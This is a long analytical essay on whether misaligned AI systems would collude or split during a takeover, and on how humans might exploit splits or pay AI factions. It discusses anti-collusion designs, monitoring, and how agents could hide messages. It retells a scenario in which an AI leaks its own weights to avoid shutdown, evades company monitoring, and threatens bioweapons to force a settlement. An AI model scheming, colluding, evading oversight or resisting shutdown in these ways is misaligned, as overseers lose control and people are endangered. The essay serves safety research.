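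An AI would have an even greater advantage in speed, since two AIs could exchange thousands of proposals while a human committee read the first. The July attack on Hugging Face gives the argument some support. The agents sent each other over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and none of them alerted a human.

The historical comparison also has a weakness, because colonial powers did fight each other, often with local allies on both sides. Their diplomats could talk freely and still disagree about who would be stronger in ten years. Frequent talks can reveal hidden information and let each side test proposals quickly, but they don't make promises enforceable. While the AIs run on a company's machines, the company can also delay, read or block messages between them, which no colonised people could do to the letters between London and Paris. This control only helps if the AIs can't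 hide messages in ordinary-looking text or find another channel, as OpenAI's agents did with folder names.

### Designing AIs that find it hard to collude

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued that people can get useful work out of very capable AIs without giving them the chance to conspire. McCluskey quotes five of his measures:

- Several different systems propose answers to the same problem and compete with each other.
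- Several different critics examine each answer, and any one of them can expose a deception.
- The proposers and the critics have opposing objectives.
- Each system is a fixed copy with no memory of earlier problems, so it makes one decision at a time.
- Each system gets only the information it needs for its task and learns little about the general situation.

The measures would make collusion harder for Yudkowsky's staple-maker. It would need every critic to keep quiet, and if there were twenty, each with an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The reward would also be divided among more AIs, with an equal split giving the designer and each critic about 5% of the universe. A critic that knows little about the wider situation may not realise that there is a conspiracy to join.

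But the 12% figure holds only if the critics choose independently, and twenty critics with the same weights would probably add little protection. Removing a critic's memory would help if the critic cares only about its own run, but it would not stop a critic from wanting something that the plan would bring about after that critic is deleted. Yudkowsky's checker needs no earlier dealings with the designer, because it can rely on the commitment alone. Drexler's measures therefore look better suited to AIs that are not yet good enough to make such commitments.

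McCluskey does not find the measures prohibitively burdensome, but he doubts that a typical software developer would adopt them unless worry about collusion was widespread. Critics that know little and remember nothing are also less useful for most other work. He estimates a 50% chance that Drexler's ideas would provide enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

Drexler's supporters and critics disagree about the burden of proof. His supporters say that dismissing a promising method requires something like a theorem, not general remarks about how clever the AIs will be. The critics accept that no such theorem exists and that some set of twenty superintelligences would fail to cooperate, but they think it is arrogant to expect much more intelligent systems to miss a bargain that would benefit all of them. They also accept that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate,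 but ask what use those would be if stronger ones arrived six months later. Drexler proposes having the weaker systems plan and test defences, and building those defences before the stronger AIs exist, so the time available matters more here than any theorem.

Another objection is that an AI with unrelated goals has no more reason to ally with a second AI than with people, as long as people have real power. On this view, each alliance would last only until one member could defeat the others, and a human alliance with one AI would be as likely as any other. The standard reply is that both AIs can still gain by removing people first. Suppose A values its own victory at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If people would otherwise shut both AIs down, A gets 0 from shutdown and 0.5 from tossing a coin with B for the universe. But people might also make A a separate offer. If they could credibly promise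 A something worth 0.6, A should take it, so the reply holds only if people have too little to offer or A does not believe them.

### A settlement in a story

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario describes a settlement between AIs from different companies. The American company OpenBrain discovers that its model Agent-4 is probably misaligned. Agent-4 expects the company to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights. They take the copy to DeepCent, where a model called Deep-1, also misaligned, already runs most of the research. Deep-1 starts a few copies of Agent-4 and negotiates with them while avoiding the company's monitoring.

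The two AIs agree to something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both models work throughout DeepCent, and Agent-4 helps make Deep-1 much more capable, after which the company renames it Deep-2. Each AI would like to cooperate for now and betray the other once it could seize power alone, but neither ever becomes able to, so the alliance holds. DeepCent made Deep-1 by retraining Agent-2, an earlier model that its spies had stolen from OpenBrain. The two models are therefore related, and their merger is closer to a deal between factions than the company names suggest.

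The United States then builds up its own model, Elara-3, which is mostly aligned and whose makers have far more computing power. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10% and expect it to fall. They control weapons in several countries and have helped make biological weapons, so they threaten to use these and offer Elara-3 a deal. The deal lets Elara-3 and humans keep the Earth. Deep-2 gets 50% of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 holds the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computers and the trust of the Chinese government.

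Two AIs that would probably lose a war thus end up with three quarters of the prize. In Fearon's model, this happens when war is much more painful for the stronger side. If Elara-3 agreed that the other two had a 10% chance of winning, it would expect 90 out of 100 from fighting, before subtracting the harm of war. It would accept 25 only if it put that harm at 65 or more. The scenario's explanation is roughly that Elara-3 dreads the deaths a war would cause and would take a smaller share rather than risk everything. The misaligned AIs know this, so its concern for people makes it easier to threaten.

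The three AIs design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce their agreement. Governments believe it will enforce an arms control treaty, and only the highest levels of the American government know about the secret division of space. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making suitable chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments keep about 90% of the world's AI computing power switched off and watch for hidden laboratories. They bring the data centres back gradually as inspectors get better ways to check what the machines are doing and the first new chips arrive. Even at the end, the AIs are not entirely sure that they gave Consensus-1 the aims they intended. The Chinese government and others that relied on Agent-4 or Deep-2 eventually lose power, and realise too late that these AIs betrayed them.

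The story shows how a settlement could work, but it is poor evidence that one would. Its author, writing with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, says that the deal could equally well have collapsed into a world war, and that he chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model. He also borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. He had first tried an ending without it, and then one in which it enforced a treaty that served many nations, but both ran into problems, so the commitment problem was hard to solve even in fiction.

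### Paying for peace with the humans' share

Deep-2 and Agent-4 mostly divided space that people might otherwise have settled, so neither had to give the other anything it already owned. Factions could do the same on a smaller scale, and this could rescue a bargain that would otherwise fail.

If A expects to win 60% of the time and B expects to win 70%, A wants at least 50 and B wants at least 60. There is only 100 to divide, so they fight. Now suppose people hold another 40, which the factions can take only if they act together and don't fight each other first. Even if they lose 10 in the attack, they have 130 to share. A could take 60 and B 70, which gives each of them 10 more than it expects from fighting the other. They can then settle even though they still disagree about who would win a war.

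| | Before people's share counts | After the factions take it |
|---|---|---|
| Total to divide | 100 | 140, less 10 for the attack |
| A's minimum | 50 | 50 |
| B's minimum | 60 | 60 |
| Left over | −10 | 20 |
| People keep | 40, if the factions' war spares it | 0 |

A losing faction has the most reason to ask people for help, but it could still be dangerous to them. It can use their offer to bargain for more from the other faction, which can give it things that belong to people.

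People can protect their 40 by increasing the losses the factions would suffer in taking it. If the factions lost more than 30 in total in the attack, they would have less than 110 to share and could not settle by this route. If they could have settled anyway, their losses would have to exceed 40 to make the attack pointless. Much also depends on the assumption that neither faction can take the humans' share alone. If the winner of a war between them could take it afterwards, each would count it as part of what it was fighting for and demand more to settle.

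The deal also has to hold after the takeover, when people would have lost their power and nobody would be left to enforce it. The takeover might also make one faction much stronger. If A would end up running the captured power stations and chip factories, B would face a growing rival, and it might prefer to leave people in control of the electricity until it could trust A. Agent-4 and Deep-1 dealt with this by mixing their copies so thoroughly that neither could do without the other. Factions with less time, or with a longer history of sabotaging each other, might not manage that before one of them approached the company.

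## How likely a split is before one AI takes control

A faction can bargain with people only while people still have something it needs. The chance that humans could use a split therefore depends on how likely the copies are to diverge before one side consolidates control.

If 400 of the company's thousand copies break with the other 600 while all of them still run on the company's servers, the 400 have a good reason to talk to the staff, who decide which version keeps running. They would lose that reason once one AI had taken control. Human leverage would probably shrink in stages before then. For example, a company that has let some copies escape can still switch off the rest, and a government that can't find the escaped copies may still control the factories that make their chips.

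### Days or years

If a takeover took only days, the AI's copies would have little time to diverge. Self-referring goals would exist from the start, and new evidence can set two copies at odds within minutes, but nobody would have time to train a successor. OpenAI's agents shared a message board for five days in July 2026 without forming rival blocs, though they had little to compete for. The AI's most likely problem in such a short takeover is that one copy reports the plan, which might help people a great deal but isn't a split.

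However, an AI's copies have more time to diverge than the length of the attack, because they can start to diverge as soon as a company runs them. If a misaligned AI waited two years in the company's data centres and then attacked for three days, its copies would have had two years of different tasks, memories and patches. An AI that understood this might attack sooner or try to keep its copies alike.

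A takeover that lasted months or years would also involve successor models, perhaps many. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or roughly one every six weeks. Suppose an AI company kept up that pace, and each new model had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of having aims opposed to those of the model before it.

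- In six months the company would train about four models, and the chance that at least one had opposed aims would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.
- In two years it would train about 17, and the chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or 83%.

The real chances would not be independent. A company reuses its methods, so if one model matched its predecessor, the next model would be more likely to match too.

If AI doubled the speed of everything a company did, the same four models would arrive in three months instead of six. The copies would have as many chances to diverge as before, but the staff would have half as long to notice. People investigate slowly. The investigation that uncovered Anthropic's pace took 11 weeks, enough time for a company finishing one model every six weeks to finish nearly two more.

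### How fast AI research is moving

That investigation produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express, the report found that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate on a combined index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, though human researchers still directed the work. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead.

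Some forecasters reacted strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on by itself than the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up this large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance. That low estimate is a good reason to take the new evidence seriously, and also a reason not to rely heavily on the model.

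In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, has spoken of a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Most people who worry about AI takeover think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

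Some of this evidence is thin. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Using OpenAI's data, he finds that the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's earlier charts had predicted. He and METR could both be right, because he used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published figures as detailed, and because models can improve quickly on tests while improving slowly at messy work.

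Research speed alone doesn't determine how soon an AI could take control. A superhuman AI researcher could write its successor in weeks, but it would still need people to run the power plants until it had robots that could. The period in between is the most promising time for a split that humans could use, because successors would be arriving quickly and people would still control much of what the AIs needed. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and it could be very short if the AI can trick or pay people to do the work.

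### A free-for-all among versions

According to one argument, any slow takeover would break down into fighting among many AIs. This assumes each AI has an unlimited goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips. Two such AIs can't both succeed, even if their goals differ only in whether the paperclips are red or blue. A software update could create a difference like this. The old version would see the new one as an enemy about to replace it, and would have to escape, sabotage the update or attack.

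If the AI waits to attack, it grows stronger, but companies also have time to create more rivals. Let P be its chance of defeating humanity if it attacks at a given time, and N the number of AIs, including itself, that would then fight for control. If each is equally likely to win that fight, the AI's chance of taking control is P/N. Both cases in the table start at P = 1% and N = 1. In the middle column, P doubles every year, up to 100%, while N grows by half. In the right-hand column, P grows by half every year while N doubles.

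| Years waited | Power grows faster | Rivals multiply faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.10% |

The AI whose power grows faster should wait between six and seven years, until it is sure of beating humanity, and then attack. The other has only a 1% chance but should attack immediately, and should do so even if its chance were 0.01%, because waiting can only make its position worse. The weakest AIs would therefore be the most reckless, and people would see a long run of failed attacks before any serious one. They would also see AIs reporting each other, and perhaps helping people to stop whichever AI was closest to winning.

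If this is right, a slow takeover would very probably include conspicuous splits. But the argument holds only if the AIs will accept nothing less than total control. Rivals that expect to lose heavily by fighting have good reason to settle. The calculation also counts every AI as a separate rival, but 200,000 copies with the same aim would count as one, so N depends on how different the AIs are.

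### Nearly identical AIs

Advanced AIs will probably be very similar to one another. A company will usually run many copies of one model rather than pay to train a new one for each job. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to rent that model than to build their own. A rival that does build its own will probably copy the method that worked, because failed training runs are expensive. Developers who use one model to help build the next will tend to pass on its alignment, good or bad.

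If so, aligned and misaligned AIs would rarely exist at the same time, and misaligned ones would coordinate easily. None would need to attack early for fear that a different kind of AI would soon replace it. They could wait for the best moment and act together, so people might get no warning.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that similar training methods produce similar aims. Companies fine-tune the same model in different ways for different jobs, and critics expect its alignment to depend on how it is fine-tuned. Defenders reply that fine-tuning only shows a sufficiently general system which task to do, without changing its aims. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, models picked up wider misbehaviour from narrow fine-tuning. These results count against the strong version of the defenders' reply, though the experiments did not measure long-term aims.

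The likelihood of a split also depends on how training goes wrong. If training produces more or less random goals, two misaligned models will probably have different ones. If it tends to produce the same simple substitute for what the developers wanted, models from separate training runs could have much the same goals. Similar goals wouldn't guarantee peace, though. If each model's goal were to get a high score for itself, the models would still be competing with one another.

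Even a single copy with unusual aims could build a faction if it knew how to align other AIs to itself. That may be much easier than aligning an AI to human values, which are hard to write down and harder to score. A copy that wanted only money, for example, could train a hundred helpers and score them by their bank balances. Of the thousand copies, one that worked on training the next model would be well placed to try this. A stray copy that would otherwise have disappeared along with its prompt could then leave lasting allies behind. The majority could use the same skill to retrain strays, so a lot would depend on who had access to the training tools.

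### Several companies, several kinds of AI

Scott Alexander, drawing on conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo, described some scenarios on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that fall between many AIs opposing one another and copies of a single AI acting together. In these scenarios, AI progresses quickly but without a sudden leap, so no model gets far ahead of the rest. Perhaps three to ten companies can train the largest models, and each company's model has slightly different values.

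Kokotajlo thought that an AI's deepest values would probably come from its main training run if developers adapted it to each job mainly through something like prompting. All the copies of OpenAI's model might then act together almost like a hive, as might all the copies of Anthropic's. These groups would make treaties with each other, and people, with their billions of competing agendas, would be at a disadvantage. There would be several AIs, but none of them would have split. If companies instead fine-tuned each copy deeply for its own job, the AI that ran missile defence might want something different from the one that ran traffic, and people would have more small groups to deal with. Alexander asked whether it would be worth encouraging such variety. Kokotajlo thought it might help a little, but that too many things had to go right first.

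In a happier version, AIs with many different values keep something like today's system of property and law, because each group fears that if the others strip one group of its rights, it will be next. Humans end up poor and with little influence, but the law still protects them. Kokotajlo put the chance of something like this working at about 5%.

Alexander expects people's ability to damage AIs to start high and then decline, until the AIs would lose very little by fighting people. He thinks the whole struggle would take place within three or four years, after which the AIs would be too far ahead for human choices to matter.

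### How long the weaker side would last

A split is little use to people if one faction destroys the other within the hour. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, offer a way to think about this for separate AIs, such as those of two companies. The leading AI starts preparing an attack, and the other, which lags behind it, prepares a defence. One AI ends up alone if:

attack time < lag + defence time

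The time each AI takes to become capable doesn't affect the result, provided it is the same for both. In one of their examples, the average lag is 60, attack time 6 and defence time 3, all in the same units, and a single winner is almost certain. In another, the averages are 15, 30 and 3, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. These inputs are only illustrations. For real AIs, they tentatively think attacks are quicker than both the lag and the defence. In computer security, for instance, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed.

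The same reasoning can apply to two factions if the lag is the delay before one realises that the other has turned against it. Suppose an attack takes five days to prepare and a defence takes two. If the slower faction notices after one day, it is ready on day three and survives. If it notices after four days, it is ready on day six, a day too late. Copies of one model would have much the same skills and might share information, so the lag between them should be shorter than the lag between companies. A faction that approached people quickly could also get their help with its defence, for example by asking the company to take the other faction's servers offline.

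### Five conditions for a usable split

For people to gain from a split, five things have to happen:

1. The copies or successors come to have opposed aims.
2. They do so before consolidation, and the split lasts long enough for somebody to act on it.
3. The factions do not settle privately.
4. People find out about the split.
5. People hold something that at least one faction wants and cannot simply take.

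If each probability is estimated given that the conditions above it are met, multiplying the five gives the chance of a usable split. Both cases below assume that a misaligned AI is trying to take over.

| Condition | Unfavourable case | Favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Aims diverge | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| In time | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| No private settlement | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| People find out | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| People hold something wanted | 0.5 | 0.7 |
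| All five | 2.5% | 22% |

All of these inputs are invented, so the true probability could be anywhere between 2.5% and 22%, or outside that range. The example does show that five conditions can each be fairly likely and still be unlikely to all hold, and that modest optimism about each makes the result nearly nine times larger. Somebody who thought that copies were very unlikely to diverge might put the first number at 0.05, which would give a result of 1.4% even with the favourable numbers for everything else.

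The conditions are also not independent, because a slow takeover would make several of them more likely. If the favourable and unfavourable cases are equally likely, the overall probability is the average of their two results, about 12%. Averaging each input first and then multiplying would give only 8%. But some conditions can make others less likely. Factions with years to form also have years to learn how to make deals with each other, and a quiet split is easier both to settle and to hide.

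There appears to be no published estimate of the chance that one misaligned AI would split before consolidating power. Kokotajlo's 5% is the closest figure, but it concerns many different AIs and people living under shared laws, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a split humans could use. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's probabilities concern whether one of several separate AIs would defeat the others.

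Which number in the table matters most depends on the kind of takeover one expects. For people who expect nearly identical AIs, whether aims diverge at all matters far more than the other four numbers. For those who expect a takeover within days, timing is the main obstacle, and the best hope is an informer. Those who expect a free-for-all can mostly take divergence for granted. For them, the outcome depends on whether the factions settle privately, since people would find it hard to miss such a noisy conflict. Private settlement is also the main obstacle in Yudkowsky's argument about AIs that read each other's code, at least once the AIs are advanced enough.

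On Alexander's account, the last row matters most. Several kinds of AI would exist for three or four years, so there might be many quarrels and plenty of time to hear about them, but people would have less to offer each year. An offer of computers or protection that could win over a faction in the first year might be worth nothing to it in the fourth.

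## What humans could offer a faction, and whether it would believe them

If the 400 copies that have broken with the other 600 decided to talk to the company, the talks would depend on how long the staff hold things the copies need, and on whether the copies believe the staff will hand those things over.

### What people hold, and for how long

| What people hold | What a faction could get from it | When it stops counting |
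|---|---|---|
| Computers and electricity | Its copies keep running, perhaps in greater numbers | When it runs on enough machines that people don't control, and can replace them |
| Physical labour | Repairs, new power stations, new chip plants | When robots can do this work without human help |
| Custody of the weights | A backup that its rival cannot delete | When it can keep safe copies of its own |
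| Information about rivals | Warning of what the other faction is doing | When it can read the company's records itself |
| The ability to shut systems down | Protection, if people take its rival offline | When the rival runs somewhere people cannot find or reach |
| Legal rights | Property and contracts that courts enforce | When courts and police can no longer act against an AI |

Information from humans would probably lose its value to a faction early, because a copy of the AI with an administrator's password can read the same logs as the staff. Physical labour would probably keep its value longest. Legal rights have no value to a faction yet, because AIs are not legal persons today.

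An offer to store its weights may appeal most to a faction that is losing. If the 600 win, they will delete the 400 or retrain them, but securely stored weights would survive that. Storing them costs the company almost nothing. But storage is worth little to a copy whose goal is about something in the world. In the discussion under *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, by Finnveden of Redwood Research, one reader suggested that companies promise never to switch an AI off for good, and another replied that an AI that wants to fetch coffee can't do that while in storage either.

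What people can offer also depends on who makes the offer. An engineer could give the 400 some computing time immediately, and a company's directors could promise money, but only a legislature could grant legal rights. Nobody has the authority to give away a share of the universe, and a company that promises one may make its smaller promises harder to believe.

### Paying an AI to give itself away

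Proposals for paying misaligned AIs mostly concern a whole model. Redwood Research's post on deals is about schemers, meaning misaligned AIs that hide their aims and act strategically. The post defines an early schemer as one with at most about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. In its opening story, a company is not careful enough with a newer model because nobody learned that an older one was misaligned and had been sabotaging safety research.

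Redwood proposes that the company offer such an AI payment for its help. The AI could sell several things:

- a demonstration that it is dangerous, for example by showing that it can reason in ways its monitors miss
- security flaws it has found in the company's systems
- the signals that copies use to collude when one of them monitors another
- honest work on safety research, where it had been holding back
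- a promise not to attempt a takeover

People could check a security flaw in an afternoon. They might need years to find out whether the AI had really stopped sabotaging research.

The AI would have few better options. It could weaken the company's defences and hope that a later misaligned AI would reward it, but the two could not agree on terms because the later AI does not exist yet. It could negotiate with people now. Redwood compares the early schemer, with some hesitation, to somebody inside a besieged city who considers opening the gates in the hope that the conquerors will be grateful. Such traitors have had mixed results. A city's defenders may have too many potential traitors to pay, while a company might need to pay only one AI or a few.

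Both sides could gain a lot from a deal. Suppose that without one, the early AI has a 1% chance of controlling the future, a later AI has 49%, and people keep control in the other 50% of cases. If the early AI gave up its own attempt, and its help cut the later AI's chance to 30%, people would keep control 70% of the time. If they promised the early AI a tenth of everything in those cases, its expected share would rise from 1% to 7%, and theirs from 50% to 63%.

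A comment on Redwood's post argues that much of the benefit of a deal may come from learning that the AI is misaligned. People who had trusted the model might then stop deploying it. Finnveden agrees, but he gives only a one in three chance that a confession would convince enough people, since many would see it as one more chatbot behaving oddly. He also roughly estimated the effect of a leading company promising a tenth of its shares to pay AIs. In worlds where AIs are scheming and nobody knows, this would cut the risk of takeover by a little over one percentage point. After allowing for the chance that we are not in such a world, he estimates a reduction of about 0.14 points, against a total risk he puts at roughly 20%. Finnveden favours deals and warns against taking these numbers at face value, but they suggest that deals would help only modestly.

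### The same choice for a losing faction

A faction that expects to lose inside the AI is in much the same position as an AI too weak to take over. Suppose the 400 copies have a 10% chance of beating both the 600 and the company, and that victory is worth 100 to them. People offer them 20 for their help. If the 400 accept and people then break the promise, the 400 will have lost their chance of winning.

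- If they fight, they expect 0.1 × 100 = 10.
- If they accept and think there is a 60% chance that people will pay, they expect 0.6 × 20 = 12.
- If they accept and put that chance at 40%, they expect 0.4 × 20 = 8.

They take the offer in the second case and refuse it in the third. They should accept when the offer times the chance of payment is more than the prize times the chance of victory. Here, that means they must think people are more than 50% likely to pay. An offer of 50 would lower that threshold to 20%. But Redwood points out that an implausibly large offer may reduce trust, and an offer of 50 with a 15% chance of payment is worth only 7.5.

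The 400 refuse at 40% only because they lose their chance of winning by asking. If they could still fight after a broken promise, the offer would be worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14, and they would take it. In practice, a copy forgets the conversation once it ends, but the company remembers what the copy told it. A cautious faction would therefore want to sell something small first, such as a minor security flaw, and see how the company responds. The company could also ask every copy, loyal or not, to bargain as if it had hidden aims. Bargaining would then not reveal whether a copy really had such aims until it accepted an offer.

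A faction should accept a smaller offer than a united AI would. Finnveden considers a united AI that values each extra share of the universe as much as the last. If people sincerely offered it half of everything, he guesses that there would be a 50% chance of them keeping their promise, and that the AI might halve that again because it can't be sure what it sees is real. The offer would then be worth about an eighth of the universe to the AI, enough to prevent only takeover attempts with roughly a 10% chance of success. Suppose instead that there are 20 equally strong factions with different aims, and a 50% chance that one of them takes over. Each faction can then expect only 2.5% of the universe from a takeover, so it would do better to accept an offer of 5% that it thinks has a 60% chance of being kept, which is worth 3%.

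One weakness of the comparison with an early schemer is that Redwood's argument relies on the later AI not existing yet, whereas the 600 are running on the same servers as the 400 and can make them an offer of their own.

### When a small payment is enough

Aversion to risk would make the 400 easier to pay, just as it would make them readier to settle with the 600. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends training AIs to get less and less value from each extra unit of resources. Forethought suggests this formula for the value of wealth w:

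u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

A larger α means more aversion to risk. The AI's utility u never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes, so it values owning the universe hardly more than being well off.

Applying the formula to the 400, with α set at 0.05 and each value multiplied by 100, makes victory worth about 99 and 20 units worth 63.

| | If every unit is worth the same | If the faction is risk-averse |
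|---|---|---|
| Fighting, with a 10% chance of victory | 10 | 10 |
| Accepting 20, trusted at 60% | 12 | 38 |
| Accepting 20, trusted at 40% | 8 | 25 |
| Accepting 20, trusted at 20% | 4 | 13 |
| Accepting 20, trusted at 10% | 2 | 6 |

The risk-averse faction accepts the offer if it sees more than about a 16% chance that humans will keep their promise, compared with 50% before. If it puts that chance below 10%, no offer would be enough, because it would think it was more likely to win than to receive what humans promised.

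In Forethought's own, more extreme example, an AI with an α of 0.01 per dollar has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay. About $394 would buy its cooperation, which is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10% a year. With an α 10,000 times smaller, the price would be about $3.94 million, which a company might still think cheap.

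The total depends on what the copies care about. If each copy values money paid to another copy as much as money paid to itself, the company needs to pay only one. If copies care only about themselves, it has to pay them all, which would cost $40 a day for the 400 and $20,000 a day for the 200,000 copies in *AI 2027*. Forethought recommends paying every copy to be safe, and well above the minimum.

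Nobody has shown that training can reliably make an AI risk-averse. Even a risk-averse AI would rebel if it were almost certain to succeed, because no promise could be more certain than that. Extreme risk aversion is also a problem, since such an AI would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than a 51% chance of receiving a larger payment. Later training might also remove the caution from some copies and not others, in which case the cautious faction would be the one worth approaching.

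Formal offers may also matter less than one would expect for AIs with small wants. Finnveden considers AIs that would be satisfied with a millionth of the universe's resources. They would get that much if people stayed in control and one person in a thousand were grateful enough to give them a thousandth of their own resources. An AI that understood this might help without any formal offer. He thinks strong promises, such as an assurance that the company will keep the AI's weights and the records of what it did, might still raise its confidence by about ten percentage points.

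### Reasons to turn down a good offer

A deal can fail even when both sides would gain from it, if each doubts the other will deliver. Suppose the 400 would sell what they know for 30, and people would offer up to 50. If each side thinks the other has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the 400 need an offer of 30 ÷ 0.9, or about 33, and people will offer up to 50 × 0.9 = 45. At 70%, the 400 need about 43 and people will offer no more than 35, so there is no deal.

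People would have good reasons to doubt a faction, which could reveal one plot and keep quiet about another. It might also be unclear who can make promises on its behalf, because a deal with one copy does not necessarily bind the others. Redwood suggests training the model on documents about the deal so that every copy knows of it. That could work for a whole model, but if the two factions run the same weights and differ only in their memories, the training would also inform the 600, so the company would have to put the terms in the 400's prompts instead.

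People might also refuse to bargain. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that many people doubt AIs could ever be real agents and may assume they will always be docile. Somebody who is certain that humans would win sees no reason to make concessions. Others might refuse because they find a faction's aims repugnant, and would rather face a stronger AI that wanted something harmless.

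The faction has more to be suspicious about, because the company controls nearly everything it sees. *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, argues that this makes honest offers pointless. The argument has four steps:

1. For every honest offer, a company could make a deceptive one that the AI cannot tell apart from it, with forged contracts and false evidence of earlier payments.
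2. The AI will therefore behave in the same way whichever offer it gets.
3. The deceptive offer costs less, because the company never pays.
4. A company should choose the cheaper of two ways to get the same behaviour.

So a rational company would never make an honest offer. An AI that understood the argument would not believe any offer, so even deceptive ones would fail.

Readers of the post objected to the first step, arguing that a forger who has never drawn up a real agreement to give an AI shares doesn't know which details would look wrong. One reader, citing Anthropic's published assessment of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, said the word "the" in an instruction to read some emails was enough to make the model suspect a test. A company that lied to 400 copies would also have to keep its story consistent across 400 conversations if the copies could compare notes.

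The third step is weakest when the offer is small. Finnveden says a company can often do a small favour more easily than it can fake the evidence for one, whereas a large promise may be easier to fake than to keep. Humans would save almost nothing by lying to a faction about an afternoon of computing time, but a great deal by lying about half the universe. This is another advantage of factions that dislike risk, since they need only small offers, which aren't worth faking.

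The fourth step leaves out the later consequences of lying. Other AIs may learn that the company lied, and a reputation for honesty is valuable in repeated dealings. One reader worried that a record of small honest deals might not reassure an AI about a single enormous one, especially if the relationship was likely to end soon after. That worry seems right, because the company is most tempted to cheat when the AI has the most at stake.

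### When the bargain changes the balance of power

Even an honest agreement is hard to maintain when the balance of power shifts. Goldstein argues that as AIs grow more capable, people become like a declining rival, who can't rely on an agreement made while the other side was weak. The hardest bargains are over things that themselves give power, such as whether people can switch an AI off or whether it may improve itself.

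Giving a faction computing power could also shift the balance. Suppose people give servers to the faction of 400. The servers are worth 20 to the faction, but they also raise its chance of victory from 10% to 30%. The faction now expects 30 from fighting and only 20 from keeping the peace, so the servers have made it stronger and given it a reason to fight. A donation to a cause the faction cares about, or a backup of its weights, would be much safer.

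The 400 face the opposite problem. Once they have told the company what they know about the 600, and the company has used it to shut the 600 down, the company no longer needs the 400 and only its good faith obliges it to pay them. A faction that foresaw this would want payment in advance, or somebody other than the company to hold the money.

Goldstein suggests that people cap improvements in AI abilities, which would make the balance of power more stable. A company could do something similar on a small scale by promising not to train a new model while it negotiates, though the faction would still have to believe the promise.

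### Making an offer believable

Redwood proposes a foundation that would hold the money. Its trustees would have a duty to represent the interests of misaligned AIs that made deals, as long as they did nothing illegal or dangerous to humanity. The company would donate on behalf of a particular AI, which would decide with the trustees how to spend the donation. The AI would then have to trust the trustees more than the company. Redwood admits that the law is not designed for this, so a lot would depend on choosing trustees who care about the job. If the foundation existed early enough, models would also read about it during training, and training data is harder to fake than a document in a prompt.

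The foundation could hold back most of the money until people can judge what the AI really did. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* argues for paying after AI has transformed the world, when checking an AI's conduct and rewarding it would both take very few resources. The company would have to keep the weights and the records until then. Delayed payment also gives the AI a stake in a future that humans control. It would suit a faction that wants solar panels in the Sahara and can wait for them, but would be no use to a copy that wants to still be running next week.

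People would have to reward a copy like that immediately. If the copies care only about their own runs, the company could let them run one day at a time in return for each day's help. Neither side could then lose more than a day's help or a day of running by trusting the other. AIs that want only quick rewards are less likely to attempt a takeover, so people gain less by making deals with them, but such a copy might still know about a plot.

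Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have also proposed that companies adopt formal honesty policies, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* Real offers would carry a special tag that means "honest", and a company that had to deceive a model for a safety test would compensate it afterwards. Companies rely heavily on tests that mislead models, though, and giving these up would make misalignment harder to find. The tag would also need protection, because a faction that got hold of it could use it to make false offers to its rivals. Agents on OpenAI's message board ran into trouble with forged names within days.

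Humans can build a record of kept promises only by making real offers, and Transformer describes one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on the welfare of its models, gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, to see whether this would stop it lying to them. In one version, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money had no more effect than an offer to take the model's objections to Fish.

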